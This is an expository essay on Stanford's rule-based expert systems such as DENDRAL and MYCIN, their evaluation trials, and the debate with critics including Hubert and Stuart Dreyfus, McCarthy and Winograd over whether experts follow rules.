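# Hubert Dreyfus and other critics of Stanford-style expert systems

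## How did Stanford's expert systems work, and how well did they perform?

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying stored rules and facts, which its builders obtained mostly from human experts. Some of the earliest and best known came from Stanford University, where the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues built programs for chemistry and medicine from 1965 onwards. Feigenbaum held that such programs could perform as well as leading specialists because specialists owe their skill to a large private stock of rules, which a patient interviewer can get out of them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer and mathematician, replied in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that experts do not work by rules at all. Other critics complained that the programs lacked common sense, relied on a model as if it were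 the world itself, or left out the social side of knowledge.

### From general methods to specialised knowledge

Feigenbaum was introduced to artificial intelligence by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who taught him at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he recalled Simon walking into class in January 1956 and announcing that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. This was the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs using heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but aren't guaranteed to. Much early work in the field, including Simon's, looked for general methods of reasoning that would work on any problem, but Feigenbaum eventually chose to build programs specialized for particular kinds of problems.

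At Stanford he led the Heuristic Programming Project, which later became the Knowledge Systems Laboratory. Its first program was DENDRAL, which he began in 1965 with Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules, meaning which atoms bond to which. A chemist supplied readings from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. The program first used rules to infer from patterns in the readings which pieces the molecule probably contained. It then generated the structures consistent with those pieces and the laws of chemical bonding. Finally, it predicted the readings each candidate would produce and ranked the candidates by how well their predicted readings matched the real ones.

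A little extra knowledge could greatly improve DENDRAL's results. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described a molecule with twenty carbon atoms for which the program's knowledge of mass spectrometry left more than 1.25 million plausible structures. When his group added a simple theory for interpreting data from a second instrument, only the correct structure remained. But in interpreting instrument data, DENDRAL rivalled human experts only on a few molecular families, those that interested the collaborating chemists and for which they had supplied rules. On those families it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts.

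Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from the generality of its reasoning. His slogan was "in the knowledge is the power". He thought the same was true of people, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. DENDRAL is good evidence for his claim about programs, but it doesn't establish the form in which a human chemist holds the knowledge, which became the main point of dispute.

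### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

Edward Shortliffe began MYCIN as his doctoral project, working with infectious-disease specialists at Stanford's medical school. The program advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, for which they often had to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory had identified the organism. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules, which let the program draw a conclusion when certain conditions held. Rule 85, which Feigenbaum printed in full, applies if the culture came from blood, the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain), the organism is rod-shaped, and the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. There is then suggestive evidence, at a strength of 0.6, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

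The program used a procedure called backward chaining. It started from a goal, looked up the rules whose conclusions bore on that goal, and treated the conditions of those rules as new goals. When it reached a condition that only the doctor could settle, it printed a question.

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, included in the 1984 book on MYCIN edited by Buchanan and Shortliffe, records a consultation about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis. Rule 92 set the top goal of finding the best drugs for the organisms likely to be responsible. This created a subgoal of working out which organisms might be present even though no culture or smear had revealed them. One rule relevant to the subgoal, Rule 578, gives evidence of 0.5 for *Pseudomonas* if the infection is meningitis, the stained sample of spinal fluid showed no organisms, the infection is bacterial,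 and the patient has serious burns. The first three conditions already held, so MYCIN displayed question 39, which asked whether this was a burn patient. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed Rule 578, listing the three conditions already met and the one outstanding. A second WHY brought up Rule 92. The doctor then answered yes, and after 43 questions in all MYCIN recommended ampicillin with gentamicin to cover four possible organisms.

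The 0.6 and the 0.5 are certainty factors, the numbers MYCIN attached to a conclusion to show how strongly the evidence supported or opposed it. Suppose two rules support the same conclusion, one at 0.6 and the other at 0.5. (Rules 85 and 578 apply to different kinds of case, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic.) The first rule leaves 0.4 of the distance to certainty uncovered, and the second covers half of what remains:

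0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The order of the rules does not affect the total, and the total cannot exceed 1, however many rules support the conclusion. In the meningitis case, Rule 545 had a factor of 0.75 for *E. coli*. One of its conditions, that the infection was bacterial, had a factor of 0.98, and multiplying the two gives the 0.74 that the program recorded. Another rule then raised the figure to 0.93.

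To get these numbers, MYCIN's builders asked doctors how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. If *h* is the conclusion and *e* the evidence, the answer is roughly

(P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*))

which is the share of the original doubt that the evidence removes. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, the builders conceded that their attempt to justify the scheme by probability theory had been flawed. The doctors' numbers mixed the likelihood of an organism with the danger of leaving it untreated, and two findings that overlapped could count twice unless whoever wrote the rules allowed for it. In practice great precision turned out not to matter. Four or five grades of strength were enough for the doctors, and the program did not break down if someone wrote 0.7 instead of 0.8. Heckerman and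 Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later showed that belief networks, a similar scheme with a firm basis in probability theory, overcome many of these limitations.

### Where the rules came from

A knowledge engineer interviews experts and turns what they say into rules a program can use. PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders at a San Francisco hospital, shows how quickly this could be done. The engineers took MYCIN, removed its rules about infections, and worked through 100 cases with one lung specialist. They wrote rules, ran more cases and showed the specialist the results. Some diagnoses were wrong even though they followed logically from what the specialist had said, which could be surprising or frustrating for the specialist. The work took fewer than 50 hours of the specialist's time and 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time, and produced 55 rules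 that, Feigenbaum noted, no medical textbook recorded. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with expert ones between about 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether diagnoses that differed by one grade of severity counted as agreeing.

Feigenbaum thought an expert needs this kind of help because he "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Doctorates and medical internships are apprenticeships for the same reason, since what the masters know is not in their textbooks.

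*The Fifth Generation* (1983), which Feigenbaum wrote with the science writer Pamela McCorduck about Japan's national computing project, turned this experience into a general theory of expertise. On their account, an expert has book knowledge plus heuristics built up over years of cases, and the knowledge engineer's task is to extract the heuristics. Those that the expert cannot state are "compiled", a term from programming, where a compiler translates a program that people can read into machine instructions that few people can read. According to the theory, an adult who ties shoelaces without thinking still has the steps learned in childhood but no longer attends to them.

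If that is right, skilled questioning should be able to recover the rules. PUFF is consistent with this prediction but does not establish it, since a set of rules can reproduce a specialist's diagnoses even if the specialist reached them some other way. MYCIN's builders were more careful on this point than *The Fifth Generation*. They wrote in *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, that they had never meant MYCIN to simulate human problem solving in any formal way.

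They also used the word "compiled" in a different sense, to describe the rules inside MYCIN. A rule that goes straight from A to B may condense several medical steps, and the condensed rule is enough for a diagnosis. But when the group built a tutoring program on MYCIN's rules, students could make little sense of the rules without the missing steps.

Interviewing experts was the slow part of the work. Feigenbaum was already calling knowledge acquisition "the bottleneck problem" in 1977, and the difficulty became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons for it. Experts criticise a rule far better when they see it go wrong on a particular patient than in the abstract, so a large collection of rules has to grow by small corrections. Different experts may describe the same field with different concepts, and the best remedy the group found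 was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of consistency. Experts in more complex fields also seemed to have less time. Attempts to manage without knowledge engineers largely failed. Stanford built a program called TEIRESIAS that let an expert trace a bad diagnosis to the faulty rule and repair it, but outside very simple fields somebody still had to translate the expert's knowledge for the program.

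META-DENDRAL, an offshoot of the chemistry project, offered a promising way round this problem. It inferred rules about how molecules break up from the recorded spectra of molecules whose structure chemists already knew. Its rules rivalled those the experts had supplied. It also found rules for one family of ringed molecules whose theory chemists had not fully worked out, and a major chemistry journal published them. The MYCIN group lacked the resources to try the same in medicine. MYCIN chained several rules together to reach a diagnosis, and it took considerable expertise to tell which of them had caused a mistake.

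### Two trials

MYCIN's builders ran two trials before the one that made it famous. In each, specialists reviewed 15 cases and approved about 75 per cent of the program's advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that this figure was hard to interpret because the judges knew they were assessing a computer, which may have made them harsher, and because nobody knew what a good human specialist would have scored.

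*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported the third trial, which dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from the same written summary. The hospital's actual treatment served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, presented in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber's score was the number of ratings, out of 80, that fell in the first two categories.

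| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
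| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of eighty. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues reported shows that the ten prescribers differed by more than chance, but not that MYCIN beat the faculty. All the scores were low, partly because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, four of the eight judges prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The trial compared drug choices with specialist opinion, on paper, for ten selected cases in which doctors had already examined the patients and written up the findings. It did not follow what happened to anyone treated on MYCIN's advice, and Stanford never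 tried the program on the wards.

INTERNIST-I, which the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers built at the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover a much wider field, all of internal medicine. After 15 person-years of work, it had profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed findings with two scores, one for how strongly the finding suggested the disease and one for how often the disease produced it. The program added up points for and against every candidate disease. If no rival explanation of the same findings scored within 90 points of the top candidate, the program accepted that candidate immediately. Otherwise, it usually asked for more information.

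*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 patients from published case conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. At these conferences, an invited expert reasons through a hard case before learning the pathologists' findings. The patients had 43 confirmed major diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-I missed 18 of these, the hospital's clinicians missed 15 and the expert discussants missed 8. The program made slightly fewer false diagnoses, naming 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while the clinicians and the discussants each named 13.

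The choice of cases helped the program. Miller and colleagues went through 42 conferences and kept only those in which INTERNIST-I had a profile for every major diagnosis. They estimated that its profiles covered only 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Its most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one patient, it attributed low potassium in the blood to a brain disorder that comes with liver disease, when low potassium is one of the triggers of that disorder. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not yet reliable enough for clinical use, and the Dreyfuses later drew on both trials to argue that expert systems fall short of experts.

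## Why did Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus deny that experts follow rules?

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher, and Stuart Dreyfus a specialist in operations research, the mathematics of planning and decision-making. Both taught at the University of California, Berkeley. Hubert's criticism of artificial intelligence began in the early 1960s, when his students at MIT told him that computers had made his lectures on knowledge and perception obsolete. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Stuart then worked, hired Hubert to assess Newell and Simon's programs. He concluded that they could solve certain kinds of problem but gave no insight into intelligence. RAND released his report in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections, and he published the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972.

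The brothers developed their account of expertise while the US Air Force was paying them to study how pilots learn to fly. At the time, the Air Force was replacing the memorising of strict emergency procedures with practice in realistic emergencies. In *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding*, Stuart Dreyfus (1981) set out the resulting five-stage model of skill and applied it to business managers. The brothers then made the model the first chapter of *Mind over Machine*.

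### Five stages, from novice to expert

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) illustrates the stages with learning to drive. A novice learns to pick out features that take no driving experience to recognise, such as the number on the speedometer, and is given rules that use them, such as shifting into second gear at ten miles per hour. The rule is the same in all circumstances, so a novice who follows it on a hill or with a heavy load can shift too soon and stall the car.

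An advanced beginner has driven enough to recognise things that nobody can fully define, such as the sound of an engine racing or straining. A few examples teach these sounds better than any list of features. The learner still follows instructions, such as to shift up when the engine sounds like it is racing, but these instructions only make sense to someone who has heard that sound.

By the third stage, competence, the driver notices so many things that weighing them all is exhausting, so the driver chooses a plan that determines what matters and what to ignore. A competent driver leaving a freeway on a curved ramp pays attention to the car's speed and forgets about the gears. After considering the road surface and the urgency of the trip, the driver may decide that the car is going too fast, and must then choose whether to ease off the accelerator or brake. No instructor can list the right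 plan for every situation, so the driver feels responsible for the choice and is relieved or shaken by how it turns out. The brothers thought this emotional involvement was essential to further progress, and cited Patricia Benner's finding that student nurses who stayed detached stagnated.

A proficient driver no longer has to choose a plan. On a wet curve, this driver feels, without working it out, that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do. An expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide. The expert has seen how so many situations turned out that a new one directly prompts a suitable response.

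The brothers called the reasoning of the first three stages, which applies rules to separate facts, calculative rationality. They accepted that experts stop to think when they have time and the outcome matters, but argued that these experts are usually questioning an intuition, perhaps by trying to see the situation another way or by asking a colleague. They called this deliberative rationality.

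### Why a program built from rules could only be competent

Feigenbaum believed that experts still use the rules they once learned, in compiled form. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace this idea to Plato. In the dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro, a religious prophet, for the standard by which he recognises pious acts. Euthyphro offers examples, but Socrates wants the rule behind them and never gets it. Plato later suggested that experts in subjects such as morality had learned the principles in another life and forgotten them. The Dreyfuses thought that compiled knowledge was the same explanation in computing terms. In both cases, the only evidence for the hidden rules is that the expert can do the task.

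Feigenbaum and McCorduck had heard answers like Euthyphro's from experts. When they suggested a rule, the expert would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or chip designs would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum and McCorduck complained that at that point "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases". They saw this as an obstacle to building a program, but the Dreyfuses took it to be a correct description of expertise.

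The Dreyfus brothers' case against expert systems rests on their view that people begin with rules and end up relying on thousands of remembered cases. When a knowledge engineer presses an expert for rules, they argued, the expert must therefore go back to the ones taught to beginners. A program can apply those rules faster and more accurately than a human beginner and draw on far more facts, so it will outperform the beginner. But it has none of the expert's cases, so it is "at best competent". In *Mind over Machine* the brothers proposed renaming expert systems "competent systems", after the third stage in their model of skill.

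The step about beginners' rules is the weakest. It fits an interview in which someone just asks the expert for rules, but good knowledge engineers did more than that. In *Research on Expert Systems*, Buchanan (1981) described the work as repeated refinement, not a bulk transfer of facts. PUFF's builders corrected its rules case by case and arrived at rules found in no medical textbook, so the specialist can't have been merely reciting lessons from medical school. META-DENDRAL inferred its rules from recorded spectra, without relying on experts' recollections.

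### Do experts really work without rules?

Most of the support for the five stages came from introspection. In 1981 Stuart asked readers to compare his descriptions with their own experience of learning a skill, and to accept his conclusions only if the descriptions seemed right.

He also cited a logic puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or A alone. In a later version, 24 people imagined that they were postal workers checking that every sealed letter carried a fivepenny stamp. Twenty-two got it right, compared with seven when the same people did the puzzle with arbitrary symbols. Stuart inferred that experience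 can supply the right response without logical reasoning. He admitted, though, that experience might instead have given people an unconscious logical understanding, and the results fit both explanations.

For a more direct test, he turned to chess. Julio Kaplan, an international master (the rank below grandmaster), played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once per second. Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games. The brothers concluded that he was playing fluently with his analytical mind fully occupied, and so must have been relying on intuition.

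The psychologists Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, object that the brothers published too little detail to judge the result. The brothers did not report how much weaker the opponent was, how Kaplan's moves compared with his normal play, or whether the arrangement distracted the opponent. If the opponent was much weaker, Kaplan could have played well below his usual standard and still come out ahead.

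Later evidence is more mixed. Robbins and colleagues (1995), cited by Gobet and Chassy, ran a controlled study with many more players. The players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied their central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention. The positions called for short-term calculation, so a defender of the Dreyfuses could argue that Kaplan relied on his general judgement of a position instead. Gobet and Chassy find this unlikely, because nearly every game between masters has moments when precise calculation is crucial.

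Time pressure also lowers the standard of play, though grandmasters still play well under it. In one experiment, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 per cent. Burns (2004) found that results in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, account for 81 per cent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, so the best fast players are mostly the best slow players too. Slow thinking could still help, because extra time could improve everyone's play by a similar amount.

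Rapid recognition is a large part of skill at chess, but calculation matters as well. In 2018, Gobet wrote that the Dreyfus brothers denied that experts search through possible moves or think analytically. Stuart and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse called this a caricature. In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (2018), they pointed out that *Mind over Machine* describes chess masters who calculate a sequence of moves and then judge the resulting position intuitively. The book's claim that experts don't solve problems applied only when things are going normally.

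Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, answered with evidence about normal situations. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had recorded strong players thinking aloud about chess positions. In all the published transcripts, the players search through possible moves, even in a position that several of them found familiar. Stuart had used de Groot's research in 1981 for a different finding, that masters see within seconds what a position is about and do not necessarily calculate further ahead than weaker players. The two findings are compatible, because a master recognises a few promising moves and then checks them. The brothers made the stronger claim that an expert normally "does not even think".

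Gobet and Chassy also object that physicists seem to develop in the opposite direction from the learners in the Dreyfuses' model, since novices approach a problem through its surface details and experts through abstract principles. They add that there is little evidence for distinct stages. The Dreyfuses acknowledged that the same person can be expert in one part of a field and hesitant in another, but this makes it hard to say what stage anyone has reached.

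### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, whose programs Hubert had attacked in 1965, came to agree with the Dreyfuses that experts rely on fast, intuitive perception, but he explained it differently. On his account, a chess player learns many patterns and links each one to a possible action. A certain arrangement of pawns near the king, for instance, suggests an attack that begins by sacrificing a bishop. The player may have found the idea by slow reasoning the first time, but afterwards retrieves it from memory. Simon called each of these links a production, and it has the same if-then form as a rule in MYCIN.

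The Dreyfuses replied that a chess position contains many patterns, which would suggest different moves, and that Simon had not explained how the player chooses one. They believed that an expert responds to the position as a whole. But if Simon is even roughly right, experts could be fast, fluent and unable to explain themselves while still using something like rules, so the behaviour the brothers described fits both accounts.

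John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and another founder of artificial intelligence, made the point more generally in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (McCarthy, 1986). He wrote that people can observe very little of what goes on in their own brains, so noticing no separate steps when they recognise a similarity doesn't prove that there are none. He also complained that the brothers had not described this ability. Stuart had suggested in 1981 that the brain might work like a hologram, which can match one whole pattern against another without listing their features. McCarthy thought that this couldn't be enough, because people also see which part of one thing corresponds to which part of another.

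Stuart Dreyfus conceded in 1981 that no argument of principle ruled out unconscious rules, though he saw not "a shred of experimental evidence" for them. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), the brothers called the rule-based picture of expertise exceedingly implausible but "not provably mistaken".

Simon's account still suggests that knowledge engineers' interviews could miss most of what an expert knows, even if all of it consists of rules. The Dreyfuses cite an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. MYCIN had about 450 rules in 1981, and Buchanan reported that another system was growing by about two rules a week once its builders had corrected the errors. At that rate, 50,000 rules would take about 480 years. This is only a rough illustration, because chess and medicine may need very different numbers of patterns.

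### "Never as good as experts"

One reason the brothers gave in 1992 for rejecting the idea that experts follow rules was that even the most complicated expert systems had failed to reach expert level. They had also explained this failure by arguing that experts don't follow rules. An explanation can reasonably draw support from the facts it explains, but this makes the programs' actual results very important.

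Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984), in *Mindless Machines*, wrote that expert systems are "never as good as experts". Their best evidence was the INTERNIST-I trial, for which they reported both the doctors' scores and the program's. The program missed more diagnoses than either group of doctors. They also discussed a checkers program that Arthur Samuel began in 1947 with rules of thumb from master players. It once beat a state champion, but after 35 years of work Samuel claimed only that it could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest.

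Another of their examples, PROSPECTOR, is less useful. Geologists had supplied this program's rules for locating minerals. Its builders gave it information about a known molybdenum deposit in Washington state, and it correctly mapped the parts that nobody had drilled, though the metal was too deep to be worth mining. A television report credited the program with finding the molybdenum. The brothers were right to correct the report, but nobody in this episode compared the program with a geologist, so it can't show that the program was worse than one.

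MYCIN does not fit their claim that expert systems are "never as good" as experts. In the trial that Yu and colleagues ran, it narrowly outscored the best of the faculty specialists. *Mindless Machines* names MYCIN, and *From Socrates to Expert Systems* describes it as a program that diagnoses blood diseases from blood tests, but neither mentions the trial. The 1992 paper doesn't mention it either, and repeats that expert systems fall short wherever anyone can check how well they perform.

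The Dreyfuses could have objected that the specialists in the trial prescribed from a written summary, without seeing the patient. In 1992 the brothers argued that people's skill depends on involvement in real situations, and that what they say they would do after only reading a description is unreliable. On this view the trial handicapped the specialists by making them reason like beginners. The objection is reasonable, but the trial also included the treatment the patients had received from doctors who had seen them, and it too scored below MYCIN's advice. Those doctors may not have been specialists in infectious disease, so the result weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

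Other research cast doubt on whether experienced people's judgement is as good as the brothers assumed. Howard, a defender of formal decision models, cited experiments in which people made poor predictions and decisions. Stuart replied in 1981 that laboratory tasks such as predicting coin flips have little to do with skilled work, and that field studies often asked experts for something they never normally produce, such as exact probabilities for stock prices 14 days ahead. Weather forecasters, who make predictions as part of their job, were a notable exception to the usual biases.

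This is a fair criticism of those studies, but it leaves little evidence for or against the superiority of experienced managers. Stuart acknowledged that he took it as an axiom. He wrote that his conclusions about the limits of models would be unjustified if experienced managers were no more skilled than new graduates. He suggested that a poker contest between professional gamblers and formal models would be a better test.

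### Thinking like an expert and performing like one

The brothers' argument conflates two claims that Hubert's earlier work had kept separate. As Brey explains, Hubert attacked both the view that human beings think by applying formal rules to symbols and the view that formal rules can express everything people know, so that a machine following them could reproduce intelligent behaviour. The second view could be true even if the first is false.

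Stanford's knowledge engineers needed only a limited version of the second. Buchanan wrote that expert systems need not be psychological models of how experts reason, as long as people who know the field can understand them. He did want programs to use the experts' own concepts and methods, so that the experts could help correct them. If experts have no rules to report, the knowledge engineer's job is harder, but a set of rules might still match the expert's results.

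Chess shows that a program can beat an expert without thinking like one. Stuart partly recognised this in 1981, when he wrote that computers already played chess quite well by brute-force calculation, which is not how human masters play. He did not think this success would carry over to business, because a chess position consists entirely of definite facts and a business problem does not. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue depended on searching huge numbers of moves, so its victory is no evidence that rules obtained by interview are enough.

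Even if experts do not follow rules, a program might reproduce what they do by following rules. The Dreyfuses needed a further reason to think it could not, and Hubert had offered one in his earlier work. A rule is useful only to someone who can tell when it applies, and this usually depends on the context. "Hot" means one thing in a sentence about the weather and often another in a sentence about Mexican food, though a Mexican dish can also be hot from the oven. A program would need a rule for choosing between the meanings, then a rule for the exceptions to that rule, and so on without an obvious end.

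This argument is about rules themselves, so it would hold however experts think. It is strongest for problems where almost anything might be relevant, and knowledge engineers deliberately avoided such problems. Buchanan advised against any task that involved an indefinite number of common-sense concepts. MYCIN needed only about a dozen types of object and 200 attributes for meningitis. The doctor at the keyboard still had to judge whether a patient counted as a burn patient or a compromised host.

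## What did the other critics object to, and how did knowledge engineers answer?

In August 1985 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Los Angeles held a panel called "Expert systems: How far can they go?" Stuart Dreyfus presented the argument that he and his brother were about to publish in *Mind over Machine*. Two computer scientists, Terry Winograd of Stanford and Brian Smith of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, also expected expert systems to remain narrowly limited, but their reasons had less to do with how experts think. Winograd had become known around 1970 for a program that obeyed typed English instructions about toy blocks, and had since come to doubt the approach behind it. Randall Davis of MIT defended expert systems. As a student at Stanford he had built TEIRESIAS, the program that helped experts trace MYCIN's mistakes to faulty rules.

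### Missing common sense

John McCarthy rejected the Dreyfuses' account of skill in 1986, but he had already criticized expert systems himself. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called them brittle because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers planned for and usually can't detect when a case is outside their scope. If a doctor enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before then.

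MYCIN's variables could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Patients were missing too, in the sense that the program asked many questions about the current patient but could not compare two patients. It would therefore have been difficult to make it learn from its cases. It also had no information about the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which researchers identified only after the program was finished.

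McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers. Some thought so, as long as someone kept its medical knowledge up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable outside research, because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second group underestimated doctors, who would know that cholera patients need fluids and would look elsewhere for how to give them. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, he told a questioner that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense. He was unsure whether MYCIN needed some of its own, but he was sure that many other kinds of program would be useless without it.

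McCarthy's remedy was to express common sense in a new kind of logic. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows from the old ones, but in everyday reasoning it can. Someone who knows that a friend has a car may decide to ask for a ride, drop the idea on learning that the car is being repaired, and return to it on learning that the car will be ready in half an hour. McCarthy's method, circumscription, lets a program assume that there are no exceptions beyond those it has reason to believe in. It can conclude that a bird flies, and a programmer can later add penguins, or exceptions to the exceptions, without rewriting what is already written. This partly answers Hubert Dreyfus's worry about an endless series of rules for applying rules, because nobody has to list every exception in advance. But somebody still has to notice the exceptions and add them, and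 McCarthy admitted that expressing common sense formally had proved very difficult.

Winograd doubted that such additions could ever be enough. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister, argued that the trouble starts before anyone writes a rule, when a programmer decides which objects, properties and relations the rules will mention. The program can then deal with a situation only in those terms, and cannot take account of anything the programmer left out. A person can look at a problem again and describe it differently when the usual description stops working.

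In the cholera example, more rules relating bacteria to antibiotics would not help, because the missing consideration is that the patient is dying. MYCIN's builders could easily have added a rule about fluids once somebody pointed out the problem, but Winograd and Flores would reply that a person had to notice the problem first.

At the panel, Davis granted that rule-based systems are "guaranteed to fail occasionally" and said that the same questions arise about human experts. The trial of MYCIN partly supports him, since some of the specialists overlooked treatable organisms, but every case fell within MYCIN's subject. The critics worried more about cases just outside it, where a doctor would often realise they should ask a colleague.

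Other builders conceded more. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them, and that programs of its type often contained no statement of the limits of their knowledge. Their answer was to choose suitable problems, expect mistakes and plan for repairs. R1, a program that worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed, was nearly cancelled three times because managers at the Digital Equipment Corporation had expected an "instant expert" and the prototype kept making mistakes. The company set up a group to sort the errors by cause and made a particular person responsible for fixing each type. About half of the 2,500 rules it added to the prototype refined existing knowledge, and the rest covered new machines and new tasks.

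PRIDE, which helped Xerox engineers design the paper path inside copiers, dealt with the problem differently. Its builders assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing, so they made the program an assistant that checked constraints, suggested changes, and prompted the engineer for guidance when it ran out of suggestions. Both solutions depend on people to notice what the program has missed. This is close to what the critics had said, but the builders saw it as no reason to give up a useful program.

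### Could common sense be typed in?

The most ambitious reply came from Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) accepted that expert systems were brittle, meaning that a program might perform very well until it reached the edge of its knowledge and then fail absurdly. They suggested that a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

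They denied that this was a limit on what explicit knowledge could do. They argued that people in unfamiliar situations fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with something they know from another field. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, compare the current to water and look for leaks, or switch the circuit off and on. If someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people can see that the machine will still work for large parts but that small ones might fall through. A typical scheduling program doesn't describe the machine in that much detail. They thought the solution was to give programs the general knowledge as well.

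Feigenbaum and Lenat still thought most of a program's power came from specialist knowledge, but they now called expert systems a "local maximum", like a hill one has to go down before climbing a higher one.

Lenat had begun the work in 1984 with a project called Cyc. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking less for the facts it stated than for what its writers had taken for granted. For example, a reader told that a furnace consumes coke to turn ore into metal can infer that the coke and the ore are each worth less than the metal. The team would enter that inference, then the more general rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them. Once Cyc knew enough, it was expected to learn faster by reading, and later by making its own discoveries.

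Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that this needed fewer than a million frames, each a structured entry for one concept, and would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. They reached the figure in several ways:

- 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each give 900,000.
- Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, had suggested that people form about four long-term memories an hour. Over the roughly 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21, this gives 800,000.

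The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because an encyclopedia entry and a memory are different things and nobody had shown that either corresponds to one frame. Lenat and Feigenbaum saw "suggestive evidence" that the programme might be possible by the end of the century, and said that building it was the way to find out how much knowledge it needed. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had started out "knowing we had little chance of success".

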